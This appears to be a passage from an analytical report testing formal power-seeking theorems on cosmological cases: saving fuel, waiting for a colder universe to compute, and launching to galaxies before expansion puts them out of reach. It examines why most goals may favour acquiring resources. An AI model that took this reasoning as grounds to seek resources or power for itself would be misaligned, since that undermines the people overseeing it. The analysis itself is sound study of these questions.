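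Suppose an agent with one log can burn it now for heat, burn it now for light, or keep it and have the same choice tomorrow. Heat and light are permanent states, and each is the same state whenever the agent reaches it. If the agent discounts future rewards, waiting is strictly best only when the unburnt log has a higher reward than either use. With three different rewards, that happens in a third of the permutations of those rewards. With $n$ ways to burn the log now, waiting is best in one permutation in $n+1$, whether or not the agent can keep the log indefinitely.

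This is consistent with Proposition 6.9. Its side condition on third actions excludes this case, because burning the log for light is a third action when one compares waiting with burning it for heat. The proposition's result about POWER does apply. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person who can keep the log has a POWER of ¾, and someone who has burnt it has ½. Saving the log therefore seeks more power, but it is still the wrong choice for most of the goals in the orbit.

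So an agent needs a reason to think that later uses will be better than present ones. It might expect to invent a better engine, or expect the same energy to do more in a colder universe. The modeller has to build this reason into the states, because the theorems don't supply it.

### What the second law settles

The second law of thermodynamics seems to favour the saver. By this law, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, where entropy measures how many microstates fit the system's coarse description. Physicists define the free energy of a system in surroundings at temperature $T$ as

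$$F = U - TS$$

where $U$ is its energy and $S$ its entropy. The most work the system can do in those surroundings is the drop in its free energy. When a fire warms a room, the energy all remains as heat, but much less of it can still drive an engine. An agent with unburnt fuel can reach the burnt state whenever it likes, and an agent that has burnt its fuel can't get it back without spending at least as much free energy from somewhere else.

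An agent can go from having the fuel to having burned it, but not back. This one-way order does not meet the copy condition, because a copy has to match in time, and an agent that saves the fuel reaches the burnt state later than one that burns it immediately.

The second law also sets only the direction of change, not a minimum speed. Coal can lie underground for 300 million years because it needs a spark to burn. Fusing hydrogen takes far more than a spark, since even the smallest stars do it at about 4 million degrees. Whether a natural store of fuel is like a sealed tank therefore depends on the particular store.

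### Stars as leaking tanks

Most of the accessible fuel is hydrogen, and a good deal of it is already alight. Adams and Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe*, estimate how long a star of mass $M$ burns hydrogen in its core as

$$\tau \approx 10^{10}\ \text{years} \times \left(\frac{M}{M_\odot}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $M_\odot$ is the mass of the Sun and $\alpha$ is between 3 and 4 for light stars. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass therefore lasts roughly 10 trillion years. The lightest stars also churn their contents from centre to surface and can burn nearly all their hydrogen, while the Sun can draw only on the region around its core. About 80% of all the stars that have ever formed have barely begun to change. Adams and Laughlin were writing in 1996, before astronomers found that cosmic expansion is speeding up, but that discovery doesn't affect how quickly a star burns.

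Their figures allow a rough estimate of the leak. They give the characteristic brightness of a present-day galaxy as 34 billion Suns. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy, so a galaxy that bright burns about a third of a solar mass of hydrogen a year. If it holds 30 billion solar masses of hydrogen, it loses about one part in 100 billion a year. For an agent that discounts by 1% a year, $\varepsilon$ is then about one in a billion. The burning of the stars would take up half of the time an agent cares about only if the agent discounted by no more than about one part in 100 billion a year.

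In nature, an agent that does nothing still loses fuel, like the one with the leaking tank, because the stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. It would have to put the stars out to save their fuel.

Stopping the Sun from burning its fuel by pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it radiates in 20 or 30 million years. That is perhaps not prohibitive, since the Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left. Slowing the burning would take less energy. Ten stars, each with a tenth of the Sun's mass, would last about a thousand times as long as the Sun. Nobody knows how to do either. Both would also have other effects, so a model of saving fuel should include those effects and the energy required.

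### Stores that last longer

Some stores last much longer than stars. Adams and Laughlin give these rough times:

| Store | What ends it | Years |
|---|---|---|
| gas between the stars | it forms new stars | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| brown dwarfs in a galaxy | they collide and ignite | 10²² |
| cold molecular hydrogen | its nuclei fuse very slowly | 10⁶⁰ |
| black hole of one solar mass | it evaporates | 10⁶⁵ |
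| black hole with the mass of a galaxy | it evaporates | 10⁹⁸ |

A galaxy's unlit gas is a reserve of fuel, but it gradually forms stars, which burn it. At present rates, a typical disc galaxy would turn its gas into stars within 5 to 15 billion years. The estimate in the table is longer because star formation slows as the gas thins out and because dying stars return some of their material. An agent that wanted to keep the gas would have to stop it from collapsing into stars.

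Brown dwarfs are a much better source of fuel. They are balls of gas with less than about 8% of the Sun's mass, too light to sustain ordinary hydrogen fusion, so almost all their nuclear fuel remains unused. Adams and Laughlin expect them to make up nearly half of the star-like objects left once ordinary stars have burnt out, though only about a tenth of the mass.

In computer simulations, two brown dwarfs that met at 200 km per second merged into an object heavy enough to burn hydrogen. Such a collision should happen by chance about once every 100 billion years in a whole galaxy. Most brown dwarfs should escape from their galaxy long before they hit anything, because encounters between stars fling them out within about 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ years.

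The ignition threshold isn't entirely fixed. Adams and Laughlin suggest that in gas much richer in heavy elements, thick clouds of ice might allow an object of only 4% of the Sun's mass to burn, very faintly. An agent that stored hydrogen in such gas would need to keep it in smaller balls to prevent it from igniting.

Even a cold ball of hydrogen wouldn't keep its fuel forever, because the two nuclei in a hydrogen molecule would eventually fuse without any heating. Ordinary matter may not last that long. Many theories of particle physics imply that protons decay, though nobody has seen it happen, and Adams and Laughlin put the possible lifetime anywhere from 10³² to 10²⁰⁰ years. If it is 10³⁷ years, the value they mostly work with, that limits how long any fuel store made of atoms can last.

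For an agent that discounts at any rate a person would recognise, such a leak is too small to matter. In a description that records only whether the fuel is still there, a brown dwarf comes very close to the state L of the sealed tank, and the swap argument holds for all but tiny margins. Only an agent with an almost unimaginably long horizon would notice the difference. (At $\gamma = 1$ every leak counts in full, however slow, but so does the decay of whatever the agent makes by burning the fuel.)

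The agent may not last as long as the fuel. To use the store later, it has to survive, remember what the store is for, and keep rivals away, all of which take free energy. The copy doesn't depend on the agent's survival, because the plan that copies burning now is to leave the fuel alone forever, and a brown dwarf can stay unlit without anyone watching it. But the extra options B and C, which are the reason an agent would normally save fuel, are worth little if the agent will probably perish before it would burn the fuel.

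### Black holes

Black holes last longer than any other fuel source. Bostrom counts energy that falls into them as wasted, whereas Adams and Laughlin expect them to be the universe's main energy sources after protons have decayed. The two views are compatible. A black hole gives off faint thermal radiation, called Hawking radiation, but it can run a heat engine only if it is warmer than its surroundings. A black hole with the mass of the Sun is about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, while the radiation that fills space today is 2.7 degrees above it, so for now the hole absorbs more energy than it emits.

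Even in a much colder universe, an agent with a black hole couldn't choose when to use the fuel. A hole of one solar mass would emit about 10⁻²⁸ watts, and larger holes emit less. Apart from any rotational energy, the agent can't get much energy out faster than that. Throwing hydrogen into a black hole also increases entropy enormously, since, as Adams and Laughlin note, black holes have the maximum possible entropy for their size and energy. In the model, an agent that does this can stay in L for an extraordinarily long time, but it has lost most of the ways out of L.

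### What delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument about unused starlight. It estimates what a civilisation loses for every year it delays settling the nearby universe.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that with very advanced technology, each star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ lives at a time, so a century's delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If he more cautiously assumes only 10 billion biological people around each star, the loss is still over 10 trillion lives a second. He says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

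In Bostrom's calculation, starlight that goes unused is lost, so delaying settlement is a pure loss for a goal that adds up worthwhile lives. He still argues that an agent with this goal should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the total, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement altogether would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

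The trade is lopsided because the leak is slow, and small stars make it even more lopsided. Adams and Laughlin expect our galaxy to still shine with the light of about 10 billion Suns when the universe is around a trillion years old, because its many small stars grow brighter as they age. If a civilisation could use that light steadily for a trillion years, one percentage point would be worth about 10 billion years of delay. This estimate leaves out the distant matter that cosmic expansion would put out of reach during the delay.

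Bostrom's result depends on the goal. He assumes that welfare adds up across people and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, though he thinks the conclusion would hold with some discounting. Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway has to weigh speed against safety, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom used the term for the loss from expanding late, but people who cite it now usually mean the loss from never expanding or from expanding badly. In the model, late expansion means spending time in L while the fuel leaks, and failed expansion means losing B and C altogether.

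## Waiting for a colder universe before computing

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a joule will allow far more computing once the universe is colder. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources early, stay dormant through the warm era and use them afterwards. Biologists call dormancy during a hot season aestivation, and the paper's "aestivation hypothesis" is that astronomers see no alien civilisations because the old ones are dormant.

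The paper assumes, citing Bostrom, that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. The power-seeking theorems could prove part of this assumption if the computations available later contain copies of those available now.

### What it costs to erase a bit

A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before. Two possible states of the cell become one, and because physical laws are reversible, the difference survives elsewhere, usually as heat in the surroundings. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, gives the least energy this takes:

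$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. The formula follows from the definition of temperature. A bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 carries entropy $k_B \ln 2$, and adding that much entropy to the surroundings takes $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat.

A machine can compute without erasing anything. It can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state, which in principle uses up energy only in loading the input and writing the output. But heat and quantum tunnelling will flip some bits, and correcting these errors requires erasure. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat erasure as the part of computing for which a civilisation can't avoid using up energy.

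### A gain of 10³⁰

The heat can always go into the cosmic background radiation, which fills space and is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K). Expansion stretches this radiation and in the long run halves its temperature about every 12 billion years. The accelerating expansion also sets a floor of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which the radiation will reach after about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 K and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules at the floor, so a joule can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits at the floor as it can now. The Earth's mass, turned wholly into energy, could then power more erasures than the whole observable universe could today.

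A civilisation only gets the full gain if it stays as cold as its surroundings, and its own waste heat warms it. The faster it spends its energy, the warmer it runs and the fewer erasures it gets in total. Sandberg and colleagues work this out for a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies that turns all its ordinary matter into energy:

| How it spends the energy | Working temperature | Total erasures |
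|---|---|---|
| today, at the background temperature | 3 K | 10⁸⁵ |
| evenly over 10³³ years | 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10⁹⁰ |
| at 10¹⁰ watts, like a large power station | 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁹³ |
| at about 10⁻⁷⁵ watts | close to the floor | 10¹¹⁵ |

The 10⁸⁵ and the 10⁹⁰ come from putting the paper's energy and temperatures into Landauer's formula. (The paper prints 10⁸⁰ where the table has 10⁹⁰, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

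Only the slowest civilisation gains the full 10³⁰. It would pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure and need roughly 10¹³⁰ years to use up its energy, and its protons may well decay long before that. Sandberg and colleagues call the 10⁻⁸ K case more realistic, because below that temperature tunnelling limits the reliability of memory and further cooling no longer helps. The background gets that cold in about 270 billion years, when the gain is still about 300 million.

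### Copies of today's computations

A small model shows how the theorems apply to waiting. Suppose an agent has enough energy for three erasures today, or for six if it waits until the background temperature has halved. Each erasure gives the agent a blank bit on which it can write a 0 or a 1, and the finished record lasts forever. The agent can leave any of 8 records if it acts now, or any of 64 if it waits.

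If the description of the world includes the date of writing, these are 72 separate terminal states, and the later set contains eight copies of the earlier one. For an agent that maximises average reward, waiting is then at least as good as acting now in eight ninths of every orbit. The majority is overwhelming at physical scales. One joule is enough for 3.5 × 10²² erasures at 3 K, so with one joule and one halving of the temperature, the number of copies has about 10²² digits.

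The argument applies again at every later date while the background is still cooling. If the cooling never stopped, an agent that followed the argument would hoard energy forever and compute nothing. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", and they avoid it only because the background temperature has a minimum.

Discounting complicates the comparison. Proposition 6.9 requires a match at every step, and a sleeping agent makes no early choices to match those of an agent that starts writing today. If a goal just counts erasures, waiting is better only for an agent that discounts more slowly than the background cools. In the long run, that means a discount rate below about one part in 17 billion a year.

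Sandberg and colleagues reply that an advanced civilisation could pause its own thinking, so that the wait would feel like an instant. If a modeller likewise counts only waking moments as steps, the timing matches. Each record that the agent could write immediately has a counterpart with the same digits after the sleep, and Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate, provided that the late agent can stop after three digits and leave the rest of its energy unused. But this model leaves out every goal about the period of sleep, just as a model built from camera images leaves out goals about what happens after the camera is gone.

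### One bit of order for one bit of error

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, denied that waiting brings the claimed gain. Bennett is the physicist who worked out how a computer can retrace its steps instead of erasing its intermediate results. Sandberg told them their summary of his argument was fair, though they had to build the detailed model themselves.

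Their objection is about where the entropy goes. The temperature of the background matters only if the background receives the heat. The aestivation argument in effect assumes a store of energy that can do a great deal of work but can't absorb entropy, so that every erasure has to heat the sky. Real matter isn't like that. The present universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium with each other, such as hot bodies near cold ones, and together they can take in entropy until they have evened out. Physicists call the remaining room for entropy negentropy. If a store has entropy $S$ and could hold at most $S_{\max}$ at the same energy, the number of bits it can erase is

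$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{k_B \ln 2}$$

The temperature of the background doesn't appear. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, at any date.

Two insulated blocks start at 400 K and 100 K, and each needs one joule to warm by one degree. A heat engine running between them can power a device that erases memory by moving its entropy into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 250 K, their combined entropy has risen by about 0.45 joules per degree, enough to erase about 5 × 10²² bits. That number is the same whether the sky outside is at 3 K or close to absolute zero.

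One might still suspect that the agent could have got more out of the blocks by waiting. The free energy of the store settles this. (Neither paper sets out the comparison in this form, but the thermodynamics is standard.) Once the background has reached a final temperature $T_f$, a store with energy $U$ and entropy $S$ can pay for

$$N_{\text{later}} = \frac{1}{k_B \ln 2}\left[\frac{U - U_f}{T_f} - (S - S_f)\right]$$

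erasures, where $U_f$ and $S_f$ are its energy and entropy after it has cooled to $T_f$. Erasing a bit into the store today raises $S$ by $k_B \ln 2$ and leaves $U$ alone, so it costs exactly one later erasure. Erasing a bit into the 3 K background takes energy out of $U$, and if $T_f$ is the floor, that costs about 10³⁰ later erasures. Bennett and colleagues say that a civilisation which does this "eats the seed corn".

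The disagreement is therefore about whether suitable places to put entropy exist. Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping* quotes a "Sanders", presumably Sandberg, as saying that a civilisation should wait "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Bennett and colleagues argue that ordinary matter is such a sink. The aestivation paper had already said that information could be erased using an ordered supply of something other than energy, such as the spins of particles, but it assumed that making such a supply takes work unless nature provides it.

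In a footnote, the paper also mentions the largest black holes as a place to put heat. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. By Landauer's formula, erasing a bit today and sending the heat there would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ times less energy than sending the heat to the background radiation, without any wait.

### The same test with the other physics

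In the model with written records, Sandberg and colleagues hold that an agent that writes three digits today has run out of energy. Bennett and colleagues hold that it can still write three more when the universe is colder, so it ends up with a choice of 64 records, just like an agent that waits. If so, the two sets of endings are copies of each other, and a patient agent has no reason of this kind to prefer either.

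Losses during the wait break the tie. Suppose leaks or accidents destroy a third of the agent's unspent resources. An agent that waits can then write four binary digits, while an agent that starts now can write three and later two more. Waiting therefore allows 16 possible records and starting now allows 32. If all of these records have different rewards, starting now is optimal in two thirds of the permutations.

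The relabelling argument is equally valid in each case, so the theorems can favour waiting, acting or neither, depending on which account of the thermodynamics is right and how much is lost during the wait.

The larger the gain from waiting, the less a loss matters. If waiting multiplies the number of erasures by 10³⁰, a civilisation could lose all but a trillionth of its store and still come out far ahead, but if waiting brings no gain, any loss favours starting now. Sandberg and colleagues aren't much concerned about burning stars, because a star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime and they suppose that a mature civilisation could turn mass into energy. The loss would matter more to an agent limited to nuclear fusion, because stars use up the fuel it would need.

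Bennett and colleagues point out that driving a computer forward at a finite speed creates entropy, much as friction does, which the aestivation paper leaves out. The entropy created by each operation is inversely proportional to the time it takes. If errors also build up at a steady rate, an operation that takes time $\tau$ creates entropy $a/\tau + b\tau$ for some constants $a$ and $b$, which is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{a/b}$. This is a reason to compute slowly, but in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the reply, Hanson argues that an agent that wants to run slowly should still start as soon as possible, since there is no "penalty for early withdrawal" on the negentropy it already has.

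### When waiting would pay after all

The reply does leave room for a waiting bonus. Bennett and colleagues say it returns once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent wasteful exchanges of heat, and has used that matter until it has all come to a single temperature. Only the difference between the warm store and the cold background is then left to exploit. For a store with constant heat capacity $C$ and temperature $T_R$, against a background at $T$, the number of erasures is

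$$N = \frac{C}{k_B \ln 2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T} - 1 - \ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

With a store at 300 K and a background at 3 K, the bracket is about 94. If the agent waits until the background is at 0.03 K, the bracket is about 9,990, or 106 times as large. An agent that used the store when the background was at 3 K, and then used each small further drop in temperature, would gain almost nothing more. Each drop of size $\Delta T$ yields a number of erasures proportional to $\Delta T^2$, while the number of drops grows only as $1/\Delta T$, so the total extra gain shrinks towards zero as the drops get smaller.

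Insulation gives the defender of waiting a better argument. An agent that computes early has to keep the resulting heat away from the background for as long as it hopes to profit from the cold. Suppose its store is at 3 K and a fraction $x$ of the heat from each erasure escapes. By the formula for $N_{\text{later}}$, each early erasure then costs about $1 + 10^{30}x$ later ones, so a leak of one part in 10³⁰ doubles the price. If the final temperature is 10⁻⁸ K instead, a leak of about three parts in a billion doubles it. Unburnt fuel in a cold ball of gas has no such heat to lose. (This calculation isn't in the exchange, though Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they haven't addressed.)

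The reply seems right about the thermodynamics. No law makes erasing information take more energy today than it will later, and the aestivation argument needs the further premise that the heat ends up in the background radiation. That premise may hold over hundreds of billions of years for any machine that could be built. In discussing their own model, Bennett and colleagues also warn that the background may not behave like an unlimited heat sink, which could undermine both arguments, and that a store will exchange heat with it more and more slowly as the radiation thins out.

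Both accounts give an agent reason to gather matter early. The civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues describe expand first and sleep afterwards. *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum post by one of the paper's co-authors, treats this as a problem for the hypothesis. Sleeping civilisations should still have machines collecting gas and stopping stars from drifting out of galaxies, and astronomers might expect to notice this activity.

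Bennett and colleagues argue that even matter that has reached equilibrium is useful. A civilisation could build an insulated box, trap some of the background radiation inside and use it to store more entropy, and it could repeat this for as long as it found matter to build with. They conclude that the cooling of the sky adds to the incentive to control as much of the universe as possible. In the model with written records, more matter means longer records. A patient agent that gathers matter therefore has options that include copies of those it would have had otherwise, as long as the gathering doesn't use up more erasures than the new matter provides.

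## Galaxies that expansion carries out of reach

The expansion of space is accelerating, so a spacecraft that leaves today can reach galaxies that no later spacecraft ever will. An agent that wants matter from those galaxies must therefore leave before they move out of reach. Even if more galaxies mean more options, whether the power-seeking theorems imply that most goals favour setting out depends on how many goals concern distant galaxies.

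### Why there is a horizon

Galaxies that gravity doesn't bind together move apart like marks on a stretching rubber band. Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor $a(t)$, which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between unbound galaxies have doubled. A map drawn with today's distances stays roughly correct, but travellers cross it more and more slowly. Once the scale factor is 2, a signal that crosses one light year of space advances only half a light year on the map. The total map distance that light can still cover is

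$$\chi = c\int_{t_0}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

where $t_0$ is the present. As *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* explains, an event horizon exists exactly when this integral is finite. (If the universe ends at some date, the integral stops there.)

In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), a constant dark energy accelerates the expansion, and distances between widely separated galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already doubled at that rate, light leaving today would cover 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured in today's distances, then 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and so on, for a total of 17.3 billion. The total is finite for the same reason that a discounted sum of rewards is. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) uses the measured expansion rate and gets 16.5 billion light years. Nothing that leaves here now can ever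 reach a galaxy that is already farther away than that.

Astronomers can see many galaxies that are out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, where light arrives with 2.8 times its original wavelength, and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field lie beyond it. Ord points out that recession passes the speed of light at 14.4 billion light years, well inside the horizon. Light we send can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance because expansion also carries the light away from us.

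### What remains within reach

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside the horizon, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. About three of them slip out every year. That is one part in 5 billion, or roughly twenty times the share of its hydrogen that a bright galaxy burns in a year. His figures for the cost of delay are:

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
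|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our Local Group |

Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed still holds with losses of this size. The reachable volume takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1%, so for an agent that values each galaxy equally, one percentage point of extra safety is worth about that much delay.

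Spacecraft are slower than light, so they can reach less of the universe. A craft that keeps up a tenth of light speed covers a tenth of the distance light does, and so a thousandth of the volume. It has to accelerate repeatedly to keep up that speed, because expansion slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes that accelerate once and then coast could reach 116 million bright galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.1 billion at 99%.

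In the same paper, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the launch would take relatively little time and energy. Machines would take Mercury apart over 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors from it. The swarm would power electromagnetic launchers, which would fire self-copying machines of 30 grams each, along with the rockets needed to slow them down. With fusion rockets, which need the most launch energy of the designs, firing two probes at every reachable galaxy would take six hours of the swarm's output. If each machine weighed 500 tons instead, the launch would take 11,400 years of output. Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as their weakest assumptions. With ten times as much coarse dust, even leaving the Local Group would become difficult.

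Much of the matter within reach may also be unusable. Ord estimates that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and it is unclear whether anyone could use either.

### Whether dark energy is fading

All of these figures assume that dark energy stays constant. The best-known evidence that it doesn't comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be separated by one distance, now about 500 million light years. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler to measure how fast space expanded at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to more than 14 million galaxies and quasars.

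The pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density is called $w$, and it stays at −1 if dark energy is constant. DESI's measurements alone fit a constant dark energy well, but the parameter values that fit best disagree mildly with those from the cosmic background radiation. Letting $w$ change over time removes most of the disagreement. In the best fit, $w$ is above −1 today and has been rising, which means dark energy is now thinning out.

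Together, the DESI and background radiation data favor a changing $w$ at 3.1 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 500 tries if dark energy were constant. Adding supernovae gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

The choice of catalogue matters because supernova distances are hard to calibrate. mosregtoday.ru's *Иллюзия новой физики*, a Russian news report, describes a test of this by Afroz and Mukherjee of the Tata Institute. They found that one major supernova catalogue and the DESI data give distances that differ by an amount that varies with redshift. When they allowed for this mismatch, the evidence for changing dark energy weakened, and a constant value fitted again. They don't claim to have refuted DESI, and their test can't account for the 3.1 sigma result, which uses no supernovae.

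The question was still open in November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model either. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that expansion may be departing from expectations, and mentions a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse. DESI has mapped 47 million galaxies and quasars, and the full analysis should appear in 2027, according to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (volny.centrum.cz).

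The horizon depends on the value of $w$ in the distant future, and Ord considers three ranges. If $w$ settles between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and an agent can still reach only finitely many galaxies. If it settles between −1/3 and 0, acceleration stops and the limit disappears. If it stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and time may end.

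The formula that DESI fits to its data would remove the horizon if it held forever. It makes $w$ a straight-line function of the scale factor, so with $w$ rising, dark energy would eventually thin out faster than matter does. Expansion would then slow down, and the integral for $\chi$ would grow without limit. (The extrapolation is simple to do, but there is little reason to trust it. The formula has two adjustable numbers, chosen to describe the past.)

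Without the horizon, delay would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach, which would help the theorems apply. But the number of reachable galaxies would also have no limit. A model that included them all would need infinitely many states, and the theorems assume finitely many. With the constant dark energy of the standard model, the number of reachable galaxies is finite.

### Stay or launch

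A small model shows what the theorems imply for an agent that can settle another galaxy. The model and its figures are original to this report.

Suppose the agent maximises average reward and can put its home galaxy to any of ten final uses, such as a garden, an archive or an observatory. If it stays at home, the distant galaxy remains untouched, so there are ten possible outcomes. If it launches, it uses up something that one of the home uses needs, which leaves nine, but it can also choose among ten fates for the distant galaxy, so there are 9 × 10 = 90 possible outcomes. Every outcome is permanent. Losing a tenth of the home uses is a far greater loss than Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of the launch energy would suggest.

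The 90 outcomes of launching contain nine separate copies of the ten outcomes of staying, so launching is at least as good in 90% of every orbit. If all 100 outcomes have different rewards, launching is strictly better in exactly 90%. With more galaxies, the majority becomes extremely large. For $N$ distant galaxies with ten possible fates each, launching leads to $9 \times 10^N$ outcomes, and $N$ could be in the billions.

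This depends on how patient the agent is. The Virgo cluster is about 50 million light years away. For an agent that discounts by 1% a year, a reward that arrives after 50 million years counts for less than $10^{-200{,}000}$ of the same reward today. Such an agent cares about the state of things during the journey, when there are ten possible states if it stayed and nine if it launched. Staying is then better in 10 of every 19 permutations, unless the rewards differ by astronomically large factors.

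### Goals that concern only some of the world

Now suppose the goal depends only on the home galaxy. Launching can't help, because it adds no home uses. It does harm if it rules out the best use, which happens in a tenth of the permutations of the ten home values. In the rest, the agent is indifferent. So launching goes from being better in 90% of cases to being better in none, with no change in the agent's abilities or in the physics.

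The large majority came from letting rewards fall on any outcome. For example, the goal of turning the home galaxy into a garden rewards 11 of the 100 outcomes: one in which the agent makes the garden without launching, and ten in which it launches and makes the garden alongside one of the ten distant fates. An agent with this goal therefore doesn't care whether it launches. There are about 142 trillion ways to spread 11 equal rewards over 100 outcomes, and only nine of them reward a single home use regardless of what happens to the distant galaxy. Launching is strictly better in 29% of that orbit, and staying is strictly better in none of it. But nearly all of those goals reward things like a garden at home if the distant galaxy holds an archive, and an observatory at home if it holds a prison.

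If the goal requires the one home use that launching rules out, only one outcome satisfies it, and an agent with this goal has to stay. Yet 90 of the 100 goals in its orbit can be satisfied only by some particular arrangement of the distant galaxy, so under the theorem they count in favour of launching. Most of the goals that favour launching are therefore about a place that isn't part of the original goal.

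Turner recognised that nobody can specify a separate reward for each state in a world with a trillion of them, so practical goals depend on features of the world, such as points scored in a game. He illustrated how this changes his results with a grid where an agent can end on either of two squares to its left or any of three to its right. Going left gives it access to a triangle, and going right gives it access to a circle and a star. If every square has its own reward, his results guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favours going right. If rewards depend only on the shapes, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

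Features can also remove the guarantee. In another of his grids, the features are the agent's coordinates, and it can end at (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 1) on the right. Permuting the weights on the two coordinates can't turn one option into the other, so under every permutation, an agent that gives both coordinates negative weights goes left and one that gives both positive weights goes right.

The galaxies behave in the same way if the agent's goal is to maximise their total value. Suppose both galaxies have the same ten possible uses, each use has a weight, and an untouched galaxy has zero value. Permuting the weights doesn't change their signs. If all the weights are positive, the agent does better by launching under every permutation, since it can put the distant galaxy to the best use and still get something at home. If they are all negative, it does better by staying under every permutation.

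| What the goal depends on | Launching is better | Staying is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| the complete outcome | 90% | 10% | none |
| the distant galaxy only | 91% | 9% | none |
| a separate score for each galaxy, added together | 82% to 91% | 9% to 18% | none |
| the home galaxy only | none | 10% | 90% |
| the sum of uses, all weights positive | 100% | none | none |
| the sum of uses, all weights negative | none | 100% | none |

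(The percentages assume that different outcomes or uses have different values. In the third row, one permutes the home scores among themselves and the distant scores among themselves, and the exact share depends on how far apart the scores are.)

In the second and third rows, "untouched" has no special standing among the eleven possible fates of the distant galaxy. Someone who thinks an untouched galaxy should stay untouched would object, as would someone who has never thought about distant galaxies and scores all eleven fates the same. If all eleven fates score the same, the third row becomes the fourth.

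The formal theory can handle a restricted set of goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines an "orbit inside" the permitted set, which counts only the permuted goals that the set includes. But its theorem requires each relabelling to turn a permitted goal that favours the smaller side into another permitted goal. If only goals about the home galaxy are permitted, swapping the rewards of "stay and make a garden" and "launch, make a garden and build a distant archive" violates this requirement, because the new goal usually depends on the distant archive.

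Turner thinks people's ways of specifying objectives are expressive enough for this condition to hold in the appropriate situations. That may be right for games, where the programmer can reward anything on the screen. For distant galaxies, the condition requires goals about them to be as available as goals about home. Whether they are depends on agents and the people who build them, so the existence of an event horizon doesn't establish it. A larger number of galaxies doesn't establish it either, since a goal about home gives the same result whether an agent could reach one other galaxy or 20 billion.

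An agent could still want distant matter for use at home, for instance as fuel or as material for defences. The model leaves this out by giving the home galaxy a fixed list of uses. Including it would require adding home outcomes that an agent can reach only with imported matter. That is possible for galaxies close enough for matter to be sent back, and it makes launching useful for some home goals because of what the matter does.

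### One direction is much like another

Cosmologists think the universe looks broadly the same in every direction. This symmetry only makes going north as good as going south, as it did for the probe halfway between two identical stars. It doesn't favour going over staying, so it isn't the symmetry the theorems need.

Going both north and south offers more outcomes than going in one direction, but only because there are more galaxies to settle. This would still be true if the northern galaxies looked nothing like the southern ones, as long as an agent could put them to just as many uses.

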